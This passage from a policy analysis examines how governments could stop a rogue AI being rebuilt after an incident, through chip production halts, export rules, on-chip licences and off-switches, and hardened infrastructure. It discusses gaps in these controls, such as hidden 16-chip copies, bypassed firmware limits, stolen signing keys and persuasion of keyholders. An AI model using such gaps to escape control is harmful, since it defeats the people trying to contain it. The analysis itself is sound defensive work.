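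Inspectors would also have more time to detect a breach of a production halt than a breach of rules on what data centres compute. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced fab before it becomes a batch of processors, which then need memory and packaging. A state that broke the halt would have to run a conspicuous factory for months to obtain its first chips, whereas an operator can switch a data centre to a different computation in minutes.

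A production halt may be hard to verify, because an idle fab can look like a working one. Owners who hope to reopen would keep the air filtered and many of the machines powered, since dust and temperature changes can ruin the cleanroom and equipment, so the building would still use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would have to check for wafers and chemicals entering the site, or insist on a full shutdown that damages the plant. If the fab is left intact, its owner could also restart production in breach of the limits, though this would be slow.

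The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, which Scher and colleagues cite, offers some precedent for watching factories this closely. It allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could monitor the gates and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. But an AI chip fits in a coat pocket, and inspectors can tell little about what it can do from the outside. The precedent is therefore more useful for monitoring a closed fab, where no chips should be leaving, than a working one.

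### How much capacity would remain after a halt

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Assuming the stock at least doubled during the year, 30 million is a reasonable round figure for its size when a halt might begin.

AI chips fail slowly. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on some 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips in a year. This probably overstates permanent losses, because technicians can repair some of the faults. If a share *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody makes new ones, a starting stock *S* shrinks to *S* × (1 − *f*)^*t* after *t* years. The table shows the result for Meta's rate, a lower rate, and a much higher rate that might apply if spare parts ran out. The last row assumes a production cap of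 one million H100-equivalents a year instead of a halt.

| Policy and annual failure rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, 3 per cent | 29.1 million | 27.4 million | 25.8 million |
| Halt, 9 per cent | 27.3 million | 22.6 million | 18.7 million |
| Halt, 25 per cent | 22.5 million | 12.7 million | 7.1 million |
| Cap of 1 million a year, 9 per cent | 28.3 million | 25.3 million | 22.9 million |

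At Meta's failure rate, about 62 per cent of the capacity would still work after five years. The remaining 18.7 million H100-equivalents could carry out nearly 290 training runs at once, each as large as the largest of 2025 and lasting three months. Alternatively, they could hold more than a million copies of Llama 3.1 405B at full precision, at 16 chips a copy. The stock would take about 65 years to fall to the 65,000 chips needed for one such training run, or 21 years at the highest failure rate in the table.

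Scher and colleagues give the working life of an AI chip as typically only a few years, but under a halt owners would probably keep chips for longer, so the stock would decline more slowly than that figure suggests. Owners usually retire chips because better ones have arrived, which would not happen under a halt. Rising prices would also give them more reason to repair old ones.

A halt would still stop the stock of chips from growing. A hundredfold increase between 2025 and 2030 implies that the stock grows about 2.5-fold each year. At that pace, 30 million H100-equivalents would become about 470 million in three years, about 20 times what would remain under a halt at Meta's failure rate. With no new chips being added, each one that inspectors registered would leave fewer to find. A halt would also make it harder for a surviving rogue AI to multiply.

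By the same arithmetic, the stock under a production cap settles at the cap divided by the failure rate, because at that size yearly failures equal yearly production. With 9 per cent failing each year, a cap of 2.7 million chips a year would hold the stock at 30 million indefinitely. A cap of one million would reduce it towards 11 million, but that would take decades. A cap that allows only for replacement, as the draft treaty intends, preserves the capacity that exists when it begins.

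Stopping or rationing production would not stop a hidden copy that needs only 16 chips. Scher and colleagues see a similar problem with monitoring only new chips, because old chips may soon be a small fraction of the total but would still be numerous. They estimate that if the world decommissioned both the supply chain and the existing chips, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Closing the fabs would leave the existing chips in place, so after an incident those chips would still have to be registered and inspected.

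### Phones, Taiwan, China and the cost

Phone processors and AI chips come from the same advanced production lines, which is a serious problem for the moratorium. Its main advantage is that anyone can see whether a fab is idle. If fabs keep making phone chips, outsiders can no longer tell from power use and deliveries whether they are also making AI chips, so inspectors have to go inside. Closing the lines altogether would restore the simple test, but it would also cut off the supply of chips for new phones, laptops and many other products.

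Scher and colleagues reply that the chips themselves are easy to tell apart, since current AI chips have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Governments could therefore close the memory and packaging lines that serve AI chips and leave the processor lines open. That seems the most practical form of a halt, but it might not last. Scher and colleagues present their description as a snapshot of current designs, and a ban on one kind of memory would encourage designers to use another. Graphics cards for gaming already run AI models with ordinary graphics memory.

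The concentration of advanced chip production in Taiwan makes monitoring simpler, but Taiwan would bear much of the loss from a halt, and few states recognise it as a country that could sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which Taiwan isn't a party. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC and so deal with the legal problem, but getting Taiwan to idle its most valuable industry would presumably still require compensation or pressure.

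China is building its own chip supply chain, so a halt that left out Chinese fabs would make China the only country with a growing stock of AI chips. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines but has made fairly advanced processors with older equipment, at greater cost. Proponents can answer that China would be a founding member of the agreement and that its fabs would close or admit inspectors like everyone else's. If China stayed out of the agreement, controls on machines and parts would slow its expansion but not stop it.

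Older chipmaking processes matter more once a banned model exists. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip made on a seven-nanometre process, performs about a third as many operations per second as an H100, so it takes three to replace one H100 for training. Memory is often the tighter limit for running a finished model, and the larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes, the same as an H100. Sixteen A100s could therefore hold Llama 3.1 405B as well as sixteen H100s, though they would run it more slowly. To prevent a rebuild, a moratorium would have to cover the previous generation of fabs as well as the most advanced ones, which means closing more fabs in more countries than a moratorium aimed only at the frontier.

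Halting production would cause a large economic loss, which can only be estimated roughly. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 15 million H100-equivalents assumed to have been added in 2026 would have cost about $470 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar, but a halt would still eliminate hundreds of billions of dollars in sales a year. The output those chips would have made possible would also be lost, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production to a ban.

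A halt would not, however, switch off any AI service that people already use, because existing chips would go on working. Ninety-one per cent of the capacity would still be there after a year. This limits the disruption, but it also makes a halt a weak measure. A halt would be much less disruptive than keeping data centres closed after an incident, and a temporary one while inspectors built their register would be less disruptive still. If a halt lasted a decade, though, engineers would leave the industry and the fabs would decay.

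### What governments already control

No government currently caps the world's production of AI chips, but several decide where chips may go. The newest American control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce. It took effect on 19 November. Earlier rules required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule to close that gap.

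A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Sites that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

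Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100's TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer between them.

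That threshold is far too high to prevent a rebuild, though it may suit the rule's purpose of keeping Chinese companies from training and running advanced models. A customer just below it could run 47 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. In about 15 days, such a customer could also complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty bans training. The rule also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it would not cover an American or European company that ran a banned model.

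Two other parts of the rule are closer to what production controls would need. Exporters now require a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The bureau may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

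The rule also tightens the duties of fabs and packaging companies. They must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless there is sufficient evidence otherwise, and designers in countries subject to the licence requirement have fewer ways to provide that evidence. So American law already requires manufacturers to distinguish AI chips from other chips before shipping them. A system of approved designs would extend that duty to every customer. The rule is better evidence that such a system is feasible than any treaty precedent, although it is too recent for anyone to know how well manufacturers will comply.

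American experience with quotas is less encouraging. Officials designed a quota, but political opposition defeated it before they had to administer it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries' imports of AI chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s per country. A government that committed to protecting the chips could have received up to twice as much. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also specified how to count imports. Chips that a company imported under an ordinary licence would have counted against the host country's allocation, while certain approved operators would have had their own allocations. After industry and allied governments protested, the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not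 enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

A narrower quota followed in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of that chip sold for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the order won't divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Because the quota is a ratio and sets no fixed total, the allowance for China and Macau doubles if American sales double.

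China's proposed controls concern technology more than finished chips. In October 2026 its government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting that of 26. The state newspaper Global Times counted 23 in AI in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, described these as ranging from advanced large models to agents. The restricted items include methods for designing AI chips whose components sit side by side on a shared base or are stacked, the kind of design that packaging plants assemble. China evidently thinks it has chip technology worth withholding, which supports the objection that a halt could not rely on Western suppliers alone.

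AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them through an API. The American rule does nearly the reverse, because it restricts remote access to chips but removes the export classification for model weights by repealing the Diffusion Rule. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. If the banned model had been open-weight, neither government's rules would stop its file from crossing a border.

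## The case for chips that refuse unauthorised AI work

Production quotas and export rules have much less effect once a chip has reached its owner. Limits built into the chip would still apply, even in an undeclared data centre. They could also make the response to an incident less disruptive than closing data centres, because hospitals and software companies could keep using approved models on the same chips that blocked a banned one. This would only work if the chip could distinguish one model from another, which most proposed mechanisms can't do.

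### Three proposals

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a broad case for on-chip limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He notes that modern phones already use cryptography to bind hardware and software together. A phone installs only approved system updates, and its owner can disable it if it is stolen. An AI chip could likewise hold an unreadable private key and use it to sign messages about itself. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could then decide what the chip may do.

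Aguirre's limits are meant to prevent superintelligence. A model could use no more than 10^27 FLOP in total, including training, and run no faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about a twenty-sixth of the first limit, and the second corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Almost any rebuilt AI would fit comfortably under both, so after an incident Aguirre's mechanisms for enforcing limits would be more useful than the specific limits he proposes.

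*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", that monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. This processor could confirm facts about the work without revealing the work itself, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain number of FLOP. It could also enforce rules, which either the chip's owner or a group of states could change, depending on the arrangement. A chip that missed a compulsory update (due every three months, say) would stop working. Governments could therefore respond to an incident by updating the rules on existing flexHEG chips, without waiting for a new chip design.

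Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes the production quotas described earlier and also relies on limits inside chips. They regard flexHEG as promising but years away, so they would begin with expiring licences and limits on how many chips can work together. They cite Intel's On Demand scheme, which lets customers activate extra features in processors they already own, as a commercial precedent.

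### What each mechanism can block

The simplest mechanism is a licence that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a fixed amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner obtains another. Withholding a licence stops both training and inference. But a licence doesn't restrict what kind of work the chip does, so a licensed chip can still run a banned model.

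Metering means the chip counts its own operations and stops at a quota. To limit a whole training run, someone has to add up the counts from thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the computation that went into it. The next chip adds its own work to the receipt and passes it on. Tracing the receipts back to the random numbers at the start of training gives the total for the finished weights.

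Quotas suit training much better than inference. The draft treaty leaves up to 10^22 FLOP of training unregulated, but the same amount of compute used for inference would let Llama process about 12 billion tokens, which is plenty for a rogue AI to do harm.

A chip could also store an approved list of other chips and exchange data only with those. Short lists would make training a large model very slow, but a group of 16 chips could still run Llama. The lists may also be becoming less effective at slowing training. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Aguirre suggests a related limit on the speed of inference, which would slow a surviving copy without stopping it.

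Inference-only chips are designed to make training inefficient. They would suit companies that only serve finished models to customers. If every AI chip were inference-only, nobody could easily train a new system with the old flaw or post-train a related model, but a hidden copy of the rogue AI would run normally.

Attestation identifies the software a chip has loaded. When a computer loads a program or a model, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file. The chip signs the fingerprint with its private key, and a verifier compares it with a list. Attestation alone doesn't block anything, but a regulator could refuse to renew the licences of chips with unacceptable reports, or a guarantee processor could reject files based on the list.

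Locking a model to particular hardware protects its weights from the start. The chips that train the model encrypt the weights before they leave the chip, and only designated chips hold the decryption key. A thief, or an AI that copied itself to an outside server, would have an unreadable file. Locking also prevents outsiders from post-training the model, because that requires decrypted weights.

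| Mechanism | Blocks training? | Blocks inference? | Recognises a particular model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Yes | Yes | No, only the chip and the quantity of work |
| Metering | Yes, above the quota | Only heavy use | No, only quantity |
| Approved list of connected chips | Large runs | Only models too large for the group | No |
| Inference-only design | Mostly | No | No |
| Attestation combined with a rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only an exact file |
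| Model locked to hardware | Only further training of that model | Yes, on all other chips | Yes, the locked model |

### A licence from signature to shutdown

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licence. The owner of an H100 sends the chip's identity number to a regulator, by email if necessary. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), and signs the file with its private key. Petrie would keep chipmakers out of the decision because they might not want the bad publicity of turning customers down.

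The chip looks for a licence when it starts up or when its last allowance runs out. It checks that the licence carries the chip's own identity number, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in its firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware). If everything matches, the chip records the licence as used and starts counting down the allowance, stopping when it reaches zero.

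An H100 runs at just under two billion cycles per second, so the allowance lasts almost six days. If the regulator learns on the first day that the chip is running a banned model and withholds the next licence, the model could still run for most of the week. The regulator has no stop signal to send, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block one. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

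At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP during a six-day licence, more than Llama's entire training required. An owner might also have saved unused licences, and ten of them would keep a chip running for about two months. Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof that an owner has used the old licences before they issue more. Shorter licences would reduce the delay before chips stop, but a brief network failure could then halt lawful work.

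A later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), largely removes the problem of saved licences. The chip generates a fresh random number for each request, and the licence is valid only for that number. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If the authorities had cut the electricity to contain a rogue AI, they could restore power without the chips resuming work, and each owner would have to apply for permission to restart. For sites without a working network, Petrie suggests delivering licences by satellite link or on storage devices.

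### Banning one model or approving the others

Enforcing a ban by sending every chip the banned model's fingerprint would stop very few people, because even the slightest change to a copy gives it a different fingerprint.

A list of approved models is much harder to get around. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models, and common programs such as simulations, as safe. Most chips used for inference would then run only signed files, and an owner who wanted to do general computing would apply for a licence. An altered copy of a rogue AI would fail the check because nobody had signed it. This is the best argument for on-chip limits as a response to an incident, because useful AI would continue and the authorities wouldn't need to find or identify the copy first.

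The drawback is that every new model, and every version a business adjusts for its own use, would need a signature. Developers with general licences would be exempt, and they are the people best able to rebuild a dangerous system. An approved model could also be the one that goes rogue. Petrie and colleagues consider making some approvals irrevocable, so that no government could take basic uses of a chip away from its owner, but they warn that a model's full danger may emerge only long after its release. To prevent a rebuild, approvals would have to be revocable, or at least expire.

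Petrie and colleagues would also exempt small clusters, arguing that malicious actors could always find that much unrestricted computing elsewhere. They call restrictions on small-scale computation "practically always largely futile". If they are right, on-chip limits offer little protection against a copy that needs only 16 chips. Imperfect limits still seem worth having, since each ordinary server that rejects the model leaves fewer places for it to run. But this reasoning supports them only as a way to make a rebuild harder, and the proposals seem to promise more than that.

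People also dispute whether a chip can recognise AI work at all. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that AI and computer graphics both consist of linear algebra, mostly multiplication and addition, so a chip can't refuse one without hampering the other. Others answered that AI chips are specialised enough for regulators to single them out. That specialisation helps a regulator decide which chips to cover, but it doesn't enable a chip to determine what a calculation is for. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that when a chip is used to search software for flaws, it can't detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them. A list of approved files removes the need to determine purpose, but it blocks everything that isn't on the list.

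Locking, by contrast, has to be in place before the incident. It can't recall an open-weight model or a file that someone has already stolen in readable form. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, it also doesn't prevent misuse by the original developer. A rogue AI could still do harm from the approved chips. For a closed model, though, the benefit could be large, because FlexHEG chips could log every transfer of the model's weights and show that they had never left a known set of chips. A complete log would be some of the best evidence officials could have that a rogue AI was gone.

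### How soon chips could have these limits

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated both on-chip limits and hardware-locked models low in technological readiness. By their standard, this means that the mechanisms that might recognise a banned model did not yet have a working prototype. Inference-only chips were closer to ready, with a medium rating, but they would let a surviving copy of the rogue AI keep running.

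Related prototypes exist, but they produce information and do not block banned models. According to Petrie and colleagues, developers have used the security features of current chips to test a model without the tester seeing the model or its developer seeing the test. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions a device that monitors a chip's power use, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on trustworthy records of how a model was trained. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location.

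A firmware update is the quickest way to add limits to existing chips. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for his licence would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the main security features required, since it accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and can reject older versions. Chipmakers would therefore have to cooperate, and owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips, which might persuade a cloud company but would hardly persuade someone hiding a few servers to run a banned model.

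Technicians could also fit extra hardware to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card with one that doubles as a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think this would be faster than redesigning the chips, though an attacker might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip. This approach would probably work best in declared data centres, where inspectors could check the installation.

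Limits built into new chips would be more secure but would take much longer to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all the leading designs would take one to four years once manufacturers started work. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

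Even then, the old chips would still exist. They would be displaced only in the sense of being too slow to be useful for building the most advanced models, and they could still run finished ones. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama, about 14 million of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents installed today would still work after 7.9 years. A halt in chip production would worsen the problem, because no restricted chips would arrive to replace the old ones. Governments that wanted both a halt and restricted chips would have to keep some fabs open to make the restricted ones.

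Determined owners may also defeat the limits. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, and users had fully bypassed the restriction by May 2022. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licences as low. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to be far stronger. It scatters thousands of security circuits across the chip. Each one checks for a valid licence and controls an essential operation, so an attacker would have to overcome most of them without damaging the chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 such circuits would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the number in an H100.

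That design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a goal suited to large training projects. By that standard, an attacker who spent a great deal of money unlocking 16 chips would matter little, but they would have enough hardware to run Llama. Much of the published design work, a good deal of it by Petrie and his co-authors, has the same focus on scale. Stopping an attack on a handful of chips is harder, and their papers give little reason to think that anyone can do it soon.

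### Who would control the off-switch

Whoever issues the licences could also withhold them from a business competitor, a political opponent or an ally in a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global scheme would have "significant potential for abuse". An accident could be just as damaging, since chips would stop permanently if the authorities lost every copy of the signing keys. The usual proposals are to store backups of the keys in several countries and to require more than one government to sign each licence.

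Choosing how many signatures to require is difficult. If every participating government has to sign, any one of them can shut down all the chips. If one signature is enough, any government can keep its own chips running, including chips that hold a banned model. A majority rule lies between the two, but would leave the United States or China dependent on the votes of others.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, chooses the first arrangement. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) explains that either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt the chips in data centres at any time. This gives the best protection against a rebuild, because a government that suspected a cover-up could act without persuading anyone else. But it would also let either country switch off the other's AI services during a dispute unrelated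 to AI.

Petrie and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the danger. Chips could verify what they are doing without enforcing any rules, which would give governments no new means of coercion. Or a chip whose licence had lapsed could still perform a basic set of permitted tasks, a "bill of rights" for its owner. Neither would help much after an incident, because a chip that only verifies would report a banned model but keep running it, and an allowance for small clusters could be enough to run a copy of the rogue AI.

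The dispute over backdoors (hidden means of access or control) has already affected sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips. Within weeks, Chinese officials were reportedly urging companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. In a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in shut-off would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He also rejected the comparison with features that disable stolen phones, because owners choose and control those features.

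Reber's last point is a good objection to Aguirre, who cites Apple's lock for lost devices as a precedent. Even if the technology is the same, a regulator would be locking somebody else's chips, whereas Apple's customers lock their own phones.

Proponents have a better answer to the charge of secrecy. An expiring licence needs no hidden connection to the chip, and Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole flexHEG design, let foreign experts review it and have sample chips taken apart to check that they match. That should reassure buyers who fear spying, but not those who fear being cut off, because the scheme is designed to allow licences to be refused. Reber's worry about attackers also remains, since they could steal the signing keys and issue themselves licences. A rogue AI would have an obvious motive to try, and the agents in the 2026 break-ins did collect credentials. Requiring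 several keys, and using different ones for different batches of chips, would limit the damage.

Customers' willingness to accept such chips probably depends on what else they can buy. A buyer who can get an unrestricted chip will usually prefer it, and a Chinese supplier might provide one. But Petrie argued in 2024 that licences could let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a 1 to 2 per cent increase in data centre costs would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and perhaps 20 per cent with strong political backing, which a serious incident might create.

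Home users are a separate problem. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares Plan A's rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a surveillance state. He notes that the plan leaves today's home computers alone. But if production of consumer hardware approached about twice its current level, governments might tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. One reader replied that he feared exactly this kind of restriction on his own computer. Alexander's comparison is fair for a plan aimed at training in large data centres, but it would be less so after an incident with an open-weight model that runs on gaming PCs, because the rogue AI could then return on the home computers that Plan A exempts.

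### Weaknesses in the cryptography

A licence scheme is secure only as long as nobody can forge the regulator's signature. A forger could write unlimited licences for any chip that uses the regulator's key to check them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing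 their methods. They did not name any algorithm or mention chips or licences in the statement, so it can't be used to judge whether any licence scheme is broken or safe.

In his 2025 design, Petrie allowed for the possibility that a cryptographic algorithm might fail. The main version checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used method that is not one of the post-quantum standards. Petrie recommended adding circuits that use other methods, including some that can resist quantum computers. Ideally, some would use no cryptography and instead compare secret numbers stored in advance. A forger would then have to defeat several unrelated checks.

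This precaution matters more for chips than for most software, which its makers can update. Petrie would build the regulator's public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody could replace it, but this also means that nobody could repair the circuit if the algorithm later failed. The US National Security Agency recently gave a similar warning about equipment in general, saying that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

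## The case for recovery without permanent control of computing

Inspections, production limits and on-chip limits would restrict computing for as long as the AI could be rebuilt. That could be permanent, because nobody can prove that every copy of the AI is gone. Some researchers would instead accept that a stopped AI may return and focus on limiting the damage it could do. Others would let rival governments police one another with threats, without a shared inspectorate.

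### Hardening what a returning AI would attack

Gruetzemacher calls for two kinds of resilience. One keeps an AI from reaching a position where humans could never regain control, and the other ensures that the public can survive containment.

For the first kind, experts would list every condition that must hold for humans to regain control after an AI has escaped. Engineers would then secure each condition with physical or mathematical limits that no AI can get around, however clever it is. In one of Gruetzemacher's two examples, autonomous robots would stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly sent them a cryptographic authorisation. The robot's hardware or firmware would check the authorisation, so ordinary software couldn't override the check. This works much like an expiring chip licence. A returning AI that seized a warehouse full of robots would lose the use of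 them when the authorisation ran out.

The other example is electricity, where large power plants and grids would keep a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. Two people would have to authenticate physically to restart the system. In a second outbreak, officials could cut the power even if the AI controlled the grid's software, and the AI couldn't turn it back on. Backup generators at data centres would need the same kind of switch, because otherwise a site could keep running without the grid.

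Gruetzemacher also proposes monitoring equipment for genetic engineering and for atomically precise manufacturing, a still hypothetical way of building objects atom by atom. An AI that restarts on a rented server has no laboratory, so it would need someone else's equipment to make a pathogen. He concedes that the politics of such regulation would be harder than the engineering.

The second kind of resilience includes secure supplies of food and medicine, spare capacity in the power system and plans for keeping governments running. These measures help indirectly, by making containment less damaging. In his framework, officials should impose a form of containment only when the AI's damage approaches the damage that the containment would do. If cutting off a region's networks would cost $10 billion, officials would wait until the AI had done about that much harm. If hospitals and food distributors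 learnt to work offline and the cost fell to $2 billion, officials could act at a fifth of the damage. This would matter especially in a second outbreak, because people who had just lived through one shutdown would probably resist another.

The political case for this approach is fairly strong. A country can begin alone, without giving up any lead in AI, and a sturdier grid is useful even if the AI never returns. A July 2026 RAND report suggests that handling AI incidents well could give a country an advantage over its rivals. Participants in a RAND exercise about a rogue AI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), named three capabilities to build before a crisis: sturdier infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan.

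Governments have done little to build resilience. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe. One explanation, from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, is that resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and intervening against AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large. Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could manage the first kind of resilience, and he accepts that many of the measures may have little effect unless most of the world adopts them. This weakens his claim that resilience is the easier path, since chip controls face the same problem.

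Resilience does offer protection that doesn't depend on how the AI came back. Controls on computing are weakest against a copy that needs only 16 chips. A manual switch at a power station works equally well against that copy, a modified version of it or a newly trained system. The Knight essay similarly calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

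### Whether defence can keep up

Scher and colleagues considered this approach in their draft agreement and rejected it as insufficient. They expect advanced AI to enable some attacks that are cheap to carry out but too difficult to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defence would eventually succeed, it may come too late. It may one day be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period in which AI can attack those systems before anyone has finished securing them. They also expect a superintelligence to invent kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for.

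Gruetzemacher's optimism draws on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater. They start from the limits that computation, information theory and physics place on any attacker, and imagine Alice sending Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and change to post-quantum cryptography. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is destroyed after one use. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so extra intelligence doesn't help AIvan. The pad doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem, so the kind of weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 wouldn't affect it. But Alice and Bob must deliver and guard the pads, which is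 impractical for most of what computers do.

AIvan could still try to persuade the keyholders. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposure, and they recommend requiring several people to approve anything important. If an AI had a 20 per cent chance of persuading each keyholder and needed all five, its chance of success would be 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, assuming the five decide independently. If one forged order would fool either all of them or none, the chance would still be 20 per cent.

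*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that humans have already beaten several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. The post also argues that repeated security reviews could take years, and that there is far too much to protect, from water supplies and nuclear plants to self-driving cars. It still supports the attempt, because defending the targets of an attack would work against anyone's AI, including an open-weight model used by a criminal, while making one company's models safe protects only against those models.

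Scher and colleagues' argument is about superintelligence, and it is somewhat weaker for an AI that people have already stopped once. If investigators have its weights, they can study how it behaves and repair the security flaws it exploited. A hidden copy that restarted after four years would face four years of security improvements. Its operators might make it more capable with better tools and more chips, but it would probably still fall behind the defenders' own systems. These advantages don't help much against a pathogen, because an attacker needs only one successful release while the defender has to protect whole populations. They also don't apply to a new AI with the same flaw as the original, which could be more capable.

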